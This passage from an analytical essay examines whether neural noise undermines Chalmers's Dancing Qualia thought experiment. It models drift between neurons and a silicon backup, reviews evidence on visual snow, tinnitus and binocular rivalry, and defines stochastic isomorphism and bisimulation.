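The kicks average zero and don't depend on anything that happened earlier. If we choose units in which each signal has variance 1, the kicks must have variance 1 − *a*², because the part of the signal carried over from the last step contributes *a*².

The fraction *a* determines how slowly the noise changes. When *a* is 0, each value is unrelated to the last, as in television static, and when *a* is close to 1, the signal wanders like the candle flame. If a step lasts one millisecond, a signal with *a* = 0.9 keeps about a third of its value after 10 milliseconds, and a signal with *a* = 0.99 keeps about a third after 100.

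The two circuits may share some of their input, so their kicks can be partly alike. Let *r* be the correlation between *u* and *v*, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. If both circuits start in the same state, the correlation between their signals is 1 at first. After *n* steps it is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*²ⁿ

The last term shrinks towards zero, so the correlation between the signals approaches *r*. With no shared input and *a* = 0.9, the correlation falls to 0.12 after ten steps. With *a* = 0.99, it is still 0.82 after ten steps and falls to 0.13 after a hundred.

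Now compare an ordinary step with a step across the switch. When two quantities each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of *c*, their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2*c*, or 2(1 − *c*). Without a flip, the rest of the brain receives *A*(*t*) and then *A*(*t* + 1). The correlation between these is *a*, since the new kick is unrelated to *A*(*t*). So

variance of an ordinary step = 2(1 − *a*)

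With a flip, the rest of the brain receives *A*(*t*) and then *B*(*t* + 1), which is *a* × *B*(*t*) plus a new kick. Once the circuits have settled, the correlation between *A*(*t*) and *B*(*t*) is *r*. The new kick is again unrelated to *A*(*t*), so the correlation across the switch is *a* × *r*, and

variance of a step across the switch = 2(1 − *ar*)

The square roots of these variances give the typical sizes of the steps:

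| Fraction kept, *a* | Correlation, *r* | Ordinary step | Step across the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Slow noise therefore exposes the switch when the backup runs with its own noise and without correction. At *a* = 0.99 and *r* = 0, the jump at the switch is ten times as large as an ordinary step. Fast noise hides the switch because the signal already jumps that much at every step. When *a* = 0, the jump at the switch is the same size as an ordinary step, whatever the value of *r*.

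The circuits diverge more slowly when the noise is slow, but a flip still soon causes a large jump. With *a* = 0.99 and no shared input, the jump at a flip ten steps after a common start is typically about 0.62, already more than four times the size of an ordinary step.

The model also gives a reason to correct Aides's fifth step. If the kicks follow a bell curve, no jump is impossible for A alone. At *a* = 0.99, an ordinary step exceeds 0.42 about once in 370 steps, while with *r* = 0 about three flips in four produce a jump that large. A could produce such a jump by luck, and could even produce one at each of four moments chosen in advance, though the odds against that are roughly 19 billion to one. Aides needs only signals that A would almost never produce, not signals that it *cannot* produce.

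### What shared input can do

The size of *r* depends partly on how the surgeons wire the backup. Chalmers considers leaving both circuits connected to their input the whole time, and also isolating the backup until the flip. He says isolation would change a few details but not the moral.

However, it would change an important detail, because an isolated backup receives none of the signals that keep changing the neurons' state. The backup would therefore fall out of step even in a fully deterministic brain. If the person looked up from an apple to a window, the neurons would respond to the window and the backup would not. Somebody would have to set the backup to the right state at the moment of the flip. In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) include this step in their version of the scenario, where each visual cortex,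 the original and the silicon copy, has to be "updated" from the other at every flip. This leaves open whether a defender of Chalmers may add such a step when the brain is random.

With shared input and no updating, *r* would lie between 0 and 1. In the cortical simulation by Nolte and colleagues, a neuron's voltages in two runs with the same input had an average correlation between 0.1 and 0.4. If a signal with *a* = 0.99 had *r* = 0.4, a flip would still cause a jump nearly eight times as large as an ordinary step. This is only a rough guide, because the rest of the brain receives spikes from many neurons, not the voltage of one.

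Pooling many neurons could make the switch much harder to detect. Suppose the rest of the brain responds to the average of 100 neurons. Each has a correlation of 0.4 with its counterpart because of a signal common to all of them, while the rest of its activity is independent noise. Averaging leaves the common signal alone and divides the variance of the independent noise by 100. The correlation between the two averages is then

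0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/100) ≈ 0.985

At *a* = 0.99, the typical jump falls to 0.22, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary step, so flips would be hard to distinguish from the signal's usual movement. But noise in a real circuit is unlikely to be independent across neurons, because one extra spike affects many cells. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors, so the outcome depends on how much of the drift is common to many neurons and lasts long enough to look like a slow signal.

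### Would noticing a jolt rescue Chalmers's opponent?

Aides claims only that Chalmers hasn't ruled out the person noticing the switch. He doesn't predict that they would notice, and he grants that the noise people see with their eyes closed, or hear in tinnitus, can already seem like ABAB. He also doesn't argue that a silicon circuit would lack experience or change an experience of red into one of blue. Someone could accept everything he says about the switch and still believe in organisational invariance, but would need a better argument for it.

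His reasoning would apply equally if the surgeons built the backup from living neurons, identical in kind to the originals. Chance would make the two circuits diverge in the same way, and a flip would cause the same sort of jolt. So if the person gave a start when the silicon took over, that would be no evidence that silicon feels different from the inside.

This limits the damage to Chalmers. His opponents think the change of material could turn an experience of red into one of blue, and they need the person to be able to notice that change. But drift supplies a disturbance in a signal, which might seem like a flicker or a moment of distraction. If the person reacts to the silicon backup just as he reacts to the living one, then on the opponents' view his experience changes colour only with the silicon backup, yet this makes no difference to anything he says or does. That is nearly as hard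 to believe as the scenario Chalmers started with.

Aides therefore concludes too quickly that the thought experiment is unconvincing if noticing isn't ruled out. Chalmers offers a plausibility argument, and a small chance that the person would notice something odd doesn't make the rest of the scenario plausible. Aides does show that Chalmers can't just assume that the brain goes on exactly as it would have without the flip. If the brain is indeterministic, Chalmers would have to defend a claim about how likely the various reactions are.

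Drift is also a problem for another critique of Chalmers. Van Heuveln and colleagues distinguish a change of experience from an experience of change. Suppose Bob sees an apple as red with his own visual cortex and as blue with a silicon one. They treat Bob with the silicon cortex as a separate physical system, SiliBob, whose experience differs from the original Bob's. They argue that it doesn't follow that SiliBob experiences a change. He recalls the apple with the same silicon cortex he sees it with, so he remembers it as blue and finds nothing odd about its colour.

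Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that SiliBob is in exactly the physical state he would have been in if the silicon had been connected all along. He would have noticed no change then, so he notices none now. But he is in that state only if someone updates the silicon at the flip. In a noisy brain with a free-running backup, the rest of Bob's brain carries the effects of what his neurons did, while the silicon has its own slightly different recent past. The combination is a state that SiliBob would probably not have reached with the silicon in control from the start. He might still remember the apple as blue, but the critics can no longer infer from his physical state that he would notice nothing.

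### Why Fading Qualia is hardly affected

The Fading Qualia argument doesn't depend on an undetectable switch. In Joe, the half-silicon system, the chips stay in control, so the rest of his brain receives signals from one set of circuits with one continuous history. Nothing like the ABAB alternation arises.

The surgery might cause small jolts if Joe were awake for it, since each new chip could start in a slightly different state from the neuron it replaces. But the argument is about how Joe judges his experience at the basketball game, after the surgery is over. The earlier jolts wouldn't explain how a rational person could see pale pink at the game and sincerely call it bright red.

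Chalmers mentions a switch once in this argument, when he dismisses the idea that experience vanishes suddenly. He says that if replacing one neuron could remove a whole field of experience, we could make that field blink in and out by switching between the neuron and its chip. This would be no less strange if the person noticed the blinking or if the neuron were noisy.

Aides has a separate objection to Fading Qualia that doesn't rely on noise. He denies Chalmers's claim that nature contains no sudden jumps of the required kind. Light ejects electrons from a metal only if its frequency is above a threshold, although frequency varies continuously. Similarly, if someone cuts the fibres of a rope holding a vase one at a time, at some point the rope breaks and the vase falls.

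The vase is a weak counterexample, because the last fibres stretch before they snap and the vase passes through every height as it falls. The electron is a better one, since it either leaves the metal or doesn't. But an escaping electron's maximum energy rises smoothly from zero as the light's frequency passes the threshold. An experience that went from vivid to absent with the loss of a single neuron would have no such gradual transition.

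## Would a person notice the switch, given the noise people already see and hear?

Aides supposes that chance changes the state of the brain on the same time scale as the flicker people see with their eyes closed, the ringing of tinnitus, and split-second decisions. A note in Aides adds binocular rivalry, in which what a person sees alternates between two images. In each case, noise somewhere in the nervous system seems to affect what people experience or do, so these cases give some idea of what it would be like to switch to a backup circuit with different noise of the same kind.

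### Noise that starts in the eye

Most people in a completely dark room describe seeing dark grey rather than plain black, often with faint moving specks. Some of this probably comes from the rods, the cells of the retina that respond to dim light. A rod contains tens of millions of molecules of the pigment rhodopsin. When one of them absorbs a photon, a particle of light, it changes shape and sets off reactions that alter the current through the cell. Heat occasionally causes the same change of shape in the dark, and the rod then responds much as it would to a photon.

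Bocchero and Pahlberg (2023), in *Origin of Discrete and Continuous Dark Noise in Rod Photoreceptors*, counted these false signals in mice. In 5,052 seconds of recording from ten rods in total darkness, they found 68, or about one per rod every 75 seconds. Mice with half as much rhodopsin had about half the rate, which is good evidence that the pigment is the source. *Origin of the low thermal isomerization rate of rhodopsin chromophore* gives a longer interval of a few minutes. If a rod has 50 million rhodopsin molecules and produces one false signal every 75 seconds, each molecule changes shape by itself about once in 120 years. But a human eye has roughly 100 million rods, so at the mouse rate it would produce more than a million false signals a second.

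Rods also have a weaker, continuous noise. Bocchero and Pahlberg traced it to an enzyme, phosphodiesterase, that acts later in the chain of reactions. *Implications of dimeric activation of PDE6 for rod phototransduction* fitted a model to earlier recordings and estimated that this enzyme switches on spontaneously about 11 times a second in a mouse rod and 50 in a monkey rod.

The physiologist Horace Barlow proposed in 1956 that noise in the retina limits how dim a light people can see. A faint flash adds a few signals to those the retina already produces in the dark, and the brain has to detect the difference. The noise therefore has the same effect as a weak, constant background light. Vision researchers call this "dark light" and measure it by the strength of the real light that would have the same effect.

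Noise from the eye doesn't help Aides much. If the neurons and the backup circuit both stay connected to the same eyes, they receive the same false signals at the same moments, so these signals don't make them diverge. A person who flipped the switch in the dark would keep seeing any specks that came from the retina. Only noise that differs between the circuits can make the switch noticeable, and most of that has to arise inside the circuits.

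### Why people don't see most of their own noise

In dim light, photons reach the eye irregularly, yet the night sky between the stars looks smooth. Ross and a colleague had earlier suggested that the visual system combines signals over larger areas and longer times in dim light. In *The knowing visual self*, Ross and Burr (2008) instead favour a proposal by Michael Morgan and colleagues that the visual system estimates its own noise and sets a threshold below which we don't perceive variation.

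The evidence comes from displays of small striped patches, which look orderly when every patch has the same tilt. They look just as orderly when the tilts vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, but at 4 degrees the patches seem to point in all directions. Morgan and colleagues also found that people detect extra variation more easily when the patches already vary a little. A threshold would explain this, because the existing variation would bring the display close to the threshold and a small addition would then take it across.

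Ross and Burr conclude that people see a pattern that fits the brain's estimate of how much the tilts vary, rather than the tilt of each patch. Their own experiments on number support a similar conclusion. After looking at a large collection of dots, people judged a smaller collection to have far fewer dots than it did, in some cases less than half, yet no dots seemed to reappear when the effect wore off.

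If experience depends on summaries like these, the neurons and the backup circuit could differ in many details without the person noticing a flip, as long as their summaries matched. The same threshold would hide a small jump at the switch but not a large one. But these experiments varied patterns on a screen, and a threshold that hides the brain's usual noise might not hide an unusual disturbance inside the brain.

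### Visual snow

People with visual snow syndrome see a lot of noise all the time. Tiny flickering dots cover their whole visual field, in any light and with their eyes closed. Patients often compare the dots to the static on an old television. About 2 per cent of people have the condition, according to *Clinical evaluation of visual snow syndrome* (Žilinskaitė-Tranas, Makarevičius and colleagues, 2026). The diagnosis requires that the dots last at least three months and come with other symptoms, such as long afterimages or poor night vision, and that no eye disease or other neurological disorder explains the symptoms better.

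The evidence so far suggests that visual snow originates in the brain rather than the eye. The main hypotheses are that the visual cortex is too easily excited and that its exchange of signals with the thalamus is disturbed. Fraser (2022), in *Visual Snow*, also attributes the condition to widespread trouble in the cortex. But Žilinskaitė-Tranas and colleagues consider neither mechanism established. For example, one centre found unusually high metabolism in part of patients' visual cortex, but nobody has yet replicated the result independently. The eye may still contribute in some cases. *Imaging the Visual Network in the Migraine Spectrum* suggests that even a temporary change in the signals from the retina could leave the brain's activity mismatched with its input.

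If visual snow comes from the cortex, it fits Aides's case better than retinal noise does, because two cortical circuits could produce different snow. A flip would then replace one set of flickering dots with another, but the dots change quickly anyway, so the person probably wouldn't notice. They might well notice if the dots became denser or brighter whenever the silicon was switched in, but that would mean the silicon's noise differed in kind from the neurons' noise, and the surgeons had built a poor duplicate.

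### Tinnitus

People with tinnitus hear a sound, usually ringing, buzzing or hissing, that has no source outside them. On one leading account, it starts with hearing loss. The brain receives weaker signals from the ear and becomes more sensitive to compensate, which also amplifies the spontaneous firing of its neurons. On another account, parts of the thalamus that have lost their normal input fall into a slow rhythm and disturb the activity of the auditory cortex. Researchers have also used the second account to explain visual snow, partly because the two conditions often occur together. Žilinskaitė-Tranas and colleagues report that 54 to 75 per cent of people with visual snow syndrome also have tinnitus, depending on the study.

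The neurons behind tinnitus may fire irregularly, but a person with ringing ears typically hears much the same tone from one minute to the next, so ringing is a poor example of a brain state that drifts randomly in a fraction of a second. Hissing is a better example, since a real hiss consists of random changes in air pressure. But a sound engineer can join two recordings of the same kind of hiss without an audible break, and a switch between two hissing circuits would probably be just as hard to hear.

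Ringing in the ears would expose the switch only if the two circuits produced different tones. Alternating between them would then sound like a warble. The tones could differ if the pitch wandered by chance in each circuit. If the pitch depends on which frequencies the ear has lost, both circuits should produce the same tone, because they are connected to the same ear.

### What noise does in binocular rivalry

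Aides has a stronger case in binocular rivalry, where noise affects a large and obvious part of what a person sees. In a typical experiment, one eye sees stripes that tilt left while the other sees stripes that tilt right. Most of the time, the person sees one set of stripes rather than a mixture. Each set lasts for a second or more before the other replaces it, and they keep alternating for as long as the person looks.

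The usual explanation is that the neurons representing each image inhibit those representing the other, so the stronger group dominates. That group gradually adapts, its response weakens, and the other group takes over. Inhibition and adaptation alone could produce a regular alternation, but real alternation is irregular. For a long time, most researchers treated noise as a detail that made the timing less predictable.

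Brascamp, van Ee and colleagues (2006), in *The time course of binocular rivalry reveals a fundamental role of noise*, argued that noise does much more than that. Four people viewed different stripes with each eye, in 16 combinations of contrast, and held down a button for whichever image they saw. When both images had full contrast, people saw each one for an average of 0.9 to 1.6 seconds at a time, depending on the person. At high contrast, the change from one image to the other took about half a second to a second, during which parts of both were visible. Sometimes the second image began to appear but the first one came back. In some conditions, as many as half of the changes that began from a given eye's image ended this way.

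Three prominent models of rivalry could not reproduce these results. They predicted changes that were much too quick and too few returns to the first image. Brascamp and colleagues explain why by picturing a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for each image. If adaptation alone moves the ball, it stays in its valley until that valley disappears, then rolls quickly into the other. It can't soon roll back because the first valley is gone. But if noise pushes the ball onto the ridge while both valleys still exist, it may stay there for a while and then fall either way. The researchers conclude that noise is about as important as adaptation and inhibition, and often more so.

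An experiment in *Altering brain dynamics with transcranial random noise stimulation* supports a causal role for noise. When the experimenters added invisibly faint noise to low-contrast rival images, viewers' perception alternated between the images faster.

None of this shows that rivalry is indeterministic. Brascamp and colleagues don't know where the noise comes from, and they point out that deterministic chaos would have the same effect in their data. Some of the noise might come from eye movements or the retina, and two circuits connected to the same eyes would share that part.

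### Flipping the switch during rivalry

Suppose the switch controls the circuit that determines which image a person sees. The neurons and the silicon each change from one image to the other every 2 seconds on average, independently of each other. Each selects the left image half the time, so at any moment there is an even chance that they select different images.

If the person flips the switch twice a second, half of those flips change the image, which adds one reversal a second. The circuit in control also continues to reverse by itself. In general,

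reversals per second = the circuit's own rate + flips per second × fraction of time the circuits disagree

= 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5

The person would see about 90 reversals a minute instead of 30. Even if reversals came as randomly as radioactive decays, the normal count would usually fall within about 5 or 6 of 30, so 90 would be far outside the normal range. Anyone who had watched the display before would probably notice the change.

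An experiment by Baker and Richard (2019), in *Dynamic properties of internal noise probed by modulating binocular rivalry*, suggests that the assumption of independence isn't far-fetched. They showed five people, including themselves, the same minute-long displays twice and compared what they reported seeing at each moment. When the contrast of the images stayed constant, the two reports agreed 53 per cent of the time, which was not reliably above the 50 per cent expected by chance. People saw each image for an average of 2.7 seconds before it gave way to the other, or roughly 0.37 reversals a second. If two circuits disagreed as often as these reports did, switching between them twice a second would raise the rate to about 1.3 reversals a second.

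People were more consistent when the display changed. Baker and Richard varied the contrast of each image at random and later repeated the same variations. Agreement rose to 72 per cent at most, so responses still often differed even with strong shared input. Their model fitted best with noise in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. This kind of noise also makes the jump at a switch stand out.

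But two viewings by one person differ in ways that two circuits in one head would not. The person might blink at different times or pay less attention on the second viewing. The rest of the brain would also send signals to both circuits and might bias the backup circuit towards the image the person was already seeing. If the circuits disagreed only a tenth of the time, two flips a second would raise the rate from 0.5 to 0.7, which would be much harder to notice.

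A single flip of the switch would also be easy to miss. Even if the circuits were independent, the flip would change the image only half the time, and the image already changes every couple of seconds. The change might seem unusually abrupt, since an ordinary change takes a noticeable fraction of a second, but other parts of the brain could smooth it out.

### Split-second decisions

To find out how much noise affects quick decisions, psychologists ask people the same question twice. For example, they might show two patches of visual static and ask which one contains a faint shape, then later show exactly the same patches and ask again. If the answer changes, the difference must come from the person. In typical experiments, people give the same answer about three times in four, whereas random guessing would do so half the time.

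Researchers use these results to estimate the ratio of internal noise, which the person adds, to external noise, which is in the pictures. Lu and Dosher (1999) report that Arthur Burgess and Brian Colborne estimated a ratio of about 0.6 to 0.8 in their 1988 experiments. The average across a much wider range of vision and hearing tasks is nearer 1.3, so the person often adds more noise than the pictures or sounds contain.

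Let *k* be this ratio. If the two kinds of noise are independent and simply add up, the correlation between the noise affecting a person's first answer and the noise affecting the second is

1 / (1 + *k*²)

This is 0.74 at *k* = 0.6, 0.61 at 0.8, and 0.37 at 1.3. If the silicon circuit had as much internal noise as the neurons, these figures would roughly indicate how similarly the two would respond to a difficult picture.

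However, the ratio depends on the task. Burgess (1986), in *On Observer Internal Noise*, found that part of the internal noise grows in proportion to the noise in the display, and that this part dominates when the display noise is easy to see. Some of this internal noise may not come from the brain at all. Ng, Pham and colleagues, in *Internal noise may not be so internal*, point out that every eye has small optical faults that degrade the image before any neuron responds. They suggest that the brain may be less noisy than it seems when researchers don't account for these faults.

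This kind of inconsistency is hard to notice in oneself, even though it is easy to measure. In many of the experiments behind the average of 1.3, the second half of a block of 100 trials repeated the first half in a different order, and the participants didn't notice. Similarly, a person whose silicon circuit was in control might pick the left patch where their neurons would have picked the right, but they would give only one answer and have nothing to compare it with. A switch in the middle of a decision might feel like hesitation or a change of mind, which are common in hard decisions.

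### Which switches would people probably notice?

Aides admits that closed-eye noise and tinnitus can already seem like ABAB, the alternating signal, which weakens his examples more than he acknowledges. He chose them because they might show the brain changing quickly by chance, but the faster a signal already changes, the less a flip disturbs it. But nobody has experienced a real ABAB signal, so his impression that ordinary noise resembles one is weak evidence that people would overlook it.

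Nobody has installed a silicon duplicate of a brain region and flipped such a switch, so any prediction is an inference from these experiments. People would probably not notice a flip that replaced one pattern of fine flicker or hiss with another, or one that happened just before a difficult decision, but they would probably notice repeated flips between circuits that had settled into different, lasting states, as in rivalry. So Aides is right that drift could expose the switch, though his best example appears only in a note.

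Chalmers's own example is much harder to disturb than rivalry. When a person looks at a red object in good light, both circuits receive a strong, steady and unambiguous input, so both should represent the object as red even if their individual spikes differ. The person would probably not notice a single flip. Many flips in quick succession would be easier to notice, because people are very good at seeing flicker. At about 10 cycles a second, people can see a light flicker when its brightness changes by around 1 per cent. If one circuit made the object seem even slightly brighter than the other did, fast switching might make it shimmer, although the person would have missed a single change of the same size.

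## Can two random systems be functional isomorphs?

Aides assumes that the backup circuit can be a good copy of the neurons and still diverge from them. Whether that is possible depends on what counts as a good copy when a circuit's next state is partly random. Chalmers requires functional isomorphs to follow the same rules and to be in corresponding states, but it is less clear what either requirement means for a noisy brain.

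### Matching the chances

Two random systems can have the same probability of doing each thing next, even though they won't always do the same thing. Putnam (1975) defined functional organisation in terms of such probabilities in *The nature of mental states*, well before Chalmers wrote about replacing neurons. He modelled an organism as a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose table gives the probabilities of its next state and its movements for every combination of present state and sensory input. A deterministic machine is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

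*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012), written in 1993, also allows for chance. It explains what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. The system's parts must correspond to the parts of an abstract machine, and whenever the system is in a state that corresponds to one of the machine's, it must go "reliably" into the state that the machine's rules require next. Chalmers adds that probabilistic machines need only "simple changes" to this definition. The philosopher Frances Egan also treats the adjustment as minor in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* (2012).

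The obvious change is to replace the required next state with a required set of probabilities. Pair each state *s* of the neural circuit with one state *m*(*s*) of the silicon circuit, so that every state has exactly one partner. The silicon is a stochastic isomorph of the neurons if, for any two neural states *s* and *u* and any input *x*,

probability of going from *m*(*s*) to *m*(*u*) on input *x* = probability of going from *s* to *u* on input *x*

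Paired states must also send the same output to the rest of the brain.

For example, suppose a unit is either quiet or active and has the following chances of being active at the next step:

| Present state | Input | Chance of being active next |
|---|---|---|
| quiet | off | 0.1 |
| quiet | on | 0.6 |
| active | off | 0.05 |
| active | on | 0.2 |

A chip whose voltage is either low or high is a stochastic isomorph of this unit if it has the same four probabilities. Matching the unit's average activity isn't enough. With the input on, the unit is active 3/7 of the time, or about 43 per cent. A chip that had a 3/7 chance of being active at every step, regardless of its previous state, would have the same average. But it would be active at both of two successive steps about 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for the original unit.

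One complication with the "simple changes" is that Chalmers's rules give the next state of each part separately. That is enough for a deterministic system, but in a random one it can leave out how the parts' states are correlated. Suppose two neurons each have an even chance of firing at the next step. In one circuit, either both fire or neither does. In another, they fire independently. Each neuron has the same chance of firing in both circuits, but a third cell that responds only when both fire will respond half the time in the first circuit and a quarter of the time in the second. The definition therefore has to require that the two systems have the same probabilities for states of the whole circuit. This matters in a real brain, where a random change in the shape of one spike might affect several synapses along the same axon.

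However, matching only whole-circuit states would be too permissive, because a single complicated component could then count as a copy of a million neurons. Chalmers wants each part of the machine to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. A silicon isomorph should therefore have a part for every neuron and the right probabilities for the combined states of those parts.

### A looser kind of match

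Exact pairing of states is stricter than it needs to be. A chip might have two slightly different low-voltage states that behave the same way, and the neuron's quiet state can't be paired with both. In 1991, the computer scientists Kim Larsen and Arne Skou defined probabilistic bisimulation, which handles this case. It sorts the states of both systems into groups so that, for each input, any two states in the same group have the same chance of moving into each of the groups. The neuron's quiet state can then share a group with both of the chip's low-voltage states. A stochastic isomorph is the special case in which every group contains one state from each system.

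Bisimulation also helps with Egan's worry that redescribing a device in Chalmers's format can give it structure it doesn't have. She has in mind models of vision and movement, but there is a similar risk with chance. Suppose a quiet neuron has a 90 per cent chance of firing when it is rested and a 30 per cent chance when it is tired. A researcher who ignores tiredness, and finds the neuron rested half the time, will record a 60 per cent chance of firing, although the neuron never has that chance. Bisimulation doesn't allow rested and tired states in the same group, because they have different chances of leading to a spike.

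If two circuits do meet the condition, no test can tell them apart. *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2005) proves that two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every test of a certain kind with the same probability. The tester can only press buttons on a black box and see how it responds. In Chalmers's scenario, the rest of the brain is the tester. The proof covers systems whose states vary continuously, as voltages do. Deng and Feng later found a simpler proof for systems with finitely many states.

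Bisimulation requires more than matching outputs. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, describe two machines that each display *a*, then *a* again, then either *b* or *c* with equal probability. One machine selects the last letter at random at the first step, and the other does so at the second. Nobody could distinguish them by watching the display, but they aren't bisimilar, because their hidden states give different probabilities for the last letter. This stricter standard fits Chalmers's principle, which concerns a system's internal organisation as well as its behaviour.

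### A backup that runs freely

In the simplest switch, both circuits stay connected to their inputs and each has its own noise. Chalmers says that the state of each circuit then "evolves appropriately". But in a random brain, both circuits can evolve appropriately, each according to its own probabilities, and still end up in different states.

Suppose a neural unit and its chip follow the table above, and both are quiet when the input comes on. The chance that they are in the same state one step later is

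0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

For a hundred such pairs with independent noise, the chance that every pair matches is 0.52¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10²⁸. The free-running backup therefore fails Chalmers's requirement of corresponding states almost immediately, as his sleeping twin does, even though every chip works perfectly.

The mismatch also affects the signals that the rest of the brain receives. If the input stays on, a neural unit that has just been active has a 20 per cent chance of being active again at the next step. If somebody flips the switch between the two steps, the rest of the brain receives the chip's signal instead. Once the states of the chip and the neuron have diverged, the chip has a 43 per cent chance of being active, regardless of what the neuron has just done. Flipping the switch therefore makes the rest of the brain about twice as likely to receive two active signals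 in a row.

### Copying the state at the flip

State copying avoids this. At the moment of the flip, the surgeons read the neurons' state and put the silicon in the corresponding state. The silicon then runs with its own noise. If the description of the state is complete, the flip doesn't change the probability of anything that happens later.

To prove this, let *z* be the state of everything relevant: the circuit in control, the rest of the brain, the body and the surroundings. Let *z*′ be the same state with silicon in place of the neurons. Because the silicon is a stochastic isomorph and nothing else is different, the chance of moving from *z*₀ to *z*₁ equals the chance of moving from *z*₀′ to *z*₁′. Without a flip, the probability of a particular course of events is

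P(*z*₀ → *z*₁) × P(*z*₁ → *z*₂) × … × P(*z*ₙ₋₁ → *z*ₙ)

The flip replaces each factor with an equal one, so the product stays the same. Any later event, such as the person saying within a minute that the apple changed colour, is a set of these courses. Its probability is the sum of their probabilities, so it also stays the same.

The proof assumes a complete description because it multiplies chances that depend only on the present state. If the surgeons recorded that a neuron was quiet but not that it was tired, they might replace a cell that had a 30 per cent chance of firing with a chip that had a 90 per cent chance.

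Chalmers doesn't describe this step, but adding it to the thought experiment is fair, because his definition requires the two systems to be in corresponding states, and in a noisy brain something has to put them there. Repeated flips would be harder, because the surgeons would have to write the chips' state back into living cells. But the argument needs only one flip, since that would already change the experience from red to blue. Chalmers himself suggests that the neural circuit might be destroyed at the flip.

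### Sharing the chance events

A more ambitious design would make the silicon repeat the neurons' actual chance events. Write *w* for the outcome of these events at each step. The rule for the next state becomes

*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *x*(*t*), *w*(*t*))

For the two-state unit, *w* could be a random number between 0 and 1, and a quiet unit with its input on would become active whenever *w* was below 0.6. If both circuits start in corresponding states and get the same *x* and the same *w*, they stay in corresponding states, as two deterministic circuits would. Chalmers's original premise would then hold, because the silicon would do whatever the neurons beside it were doing.

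But neurons get their noise from ion channels opening and vesicles releasing their contents, not from a list of random numbers, so the surgeons would have to detect each of these events and pass it to the chips at once. After the flip, the silicon would still depend on the neurons for its noise. Chalmers says the disconnected circuit is irrelevant because it no longer affects the rest of the brain, but here it would still affect it through the chips. An opponent could reasonably say the neurons were still contributing to the experience. The surgeons could instead suppress the neurons' own noise and supply both circuits with noise from outside, but the brain would then no longer be the naturally noisy one that Aides asks about.

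The design works better if the sharing stops at the flip. Until then, the neurons' chance events keep the silicon in a state corresponding to theirs, and afterwards the silicon produces its own chance events. Because the states still correspond when control switches, the proof for state copying applies without any sudden transfer of information.

### Dancing Qualia in terms of probability

With state copying, Chalmers can no longer say what the person *would* have done without the flip, but he can compare the chances. The argument becomes:

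1. Suppose that two stochastic isomorphs in corresponding states could have different experiences, so that a person sees an apple as red with his neurons and as blue with the silicon.
2. The surgeons copy the state of the neurons into the silicon and flip the switch while he is looking at the apple. His experience changes from red to blue.
3. Everything he might say, do or judge afterwards has the same probability as it would have had without the flip.
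4. So the change of colour makes him no more likely to report or judge that anything has changed.
5. It is not plausible that such a large change could make no difference to a rational person who is paying attention.
6. So the supposition is false.

The third step allows for an occasional report of a change. People sometimes think they see things flicker for no reason. Suppose that in one minute out of every thousand, someone watching an apple says its colour has just changed. If the surgeons observe 10,000 minutes that begin with a flip and 10,000 that don't, they should expect about ten such reports in each set.

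The person's reports of a change in those ten minutes were right only by luck, so they don't show that he noticed it. He was equally likely to say the same thing when the apple stayed red. In the other 9,990 minutes, the apple turned from red to blue in front of him and he said nothing about it, which is the situation Chalmers found so hard to believe. The argument therefore loses very little by relying on the weaker premise.

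Noise changes what an experiment could show. Chalmers thinks running one would be pointless, because we already know that he would report a constant shade of red. In a noisy brain, silence or an exclamation after one flip of the switch would prove little. The surgeons would need many flips, and many false flips to compare them with.

### Fading Qualia in terms of probability

Fading Qualia needs a smaller change. If Joe, the half-silicon system, and Chalmers are stochastic isomorphs in corresponding states, Joe doesn't have to say all the same things at the basketball game, but he has to be equally likely to say each of them. If Chalmers would call the uniforms bright red on 98 per cent of such evenings, so would Joe, although he supposedly sees tepid pink. Joe might occasionally say they look washed out, but no more often than Chalmers would, and so not because his experience had faded.

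Joe is therefore wrong nearly every evening, and his reports are no more responsive to his experience than before. That seems as implausible as his being wrong every time. Chalmers also extends the argument from chips to tiny people who each do the job of one neuron. In a random brain, these people would need dice as well as instructions, but the same reasoning would apply.

### A control experiment with living neurons

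Another reply to Aides works even if the backup runs freely and nobody copies its state. The control experiment described here is this report's own analysis.

Suppose the surgeons build two backups of the same circuit, one from living neurons and one from silicon. Both are stochastic isomorphs of the original, each with independent noise. All three circuits receive the same inputs, and both backups start in the same state. On each trial, a machine either leaves the original in control or switches to the living backup or the silicon one. The person is not told which.

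Drift might make both switches noticeable. Suppose the person reports something odd on 1 per cent of trials when the original stays in control and on 30 per cent when the living backup takes over. He must then also report something odd on 30 per cent of trials when the silicon backup takes over, because the two backups have the same transition probabilities and have drifted under the same conditions. They are therefore equally likely to be in any given state when the switch flips, and equally likely to do any given thing afterwards. The details of his reports must also match. If he says that the apple flickered on 5 per cent of the living trials, he will say so on about 5 per cent of the silicon trials.

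Drift, not silicon, therefore explains the whole rise from 1 to 30 per cent. A reliably higher figure for silicon, say 40 per cent, wouldn't be evidence against organisational invariance either. It would show that the chips didn't have the neurons' probabilities, and the principle doesn't apply to such chips.

With this comparison, Chalmers can accept everything Aides says about drift and still make a version of the Dancing Qualia argument. If the material mattered, the apple would look blue to the person only when the silicon took over, yet the person would be no more likely to notice something.

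This version is somewhat weaker than the one with state copying, because the jolt from drift might hide the change from red to blue, just as people often miss large changes in a picture when a brief flicker hides the moment of change. But people are much less likely to miss a change in what they are attending to, and the apple would still look blue after the jolt.

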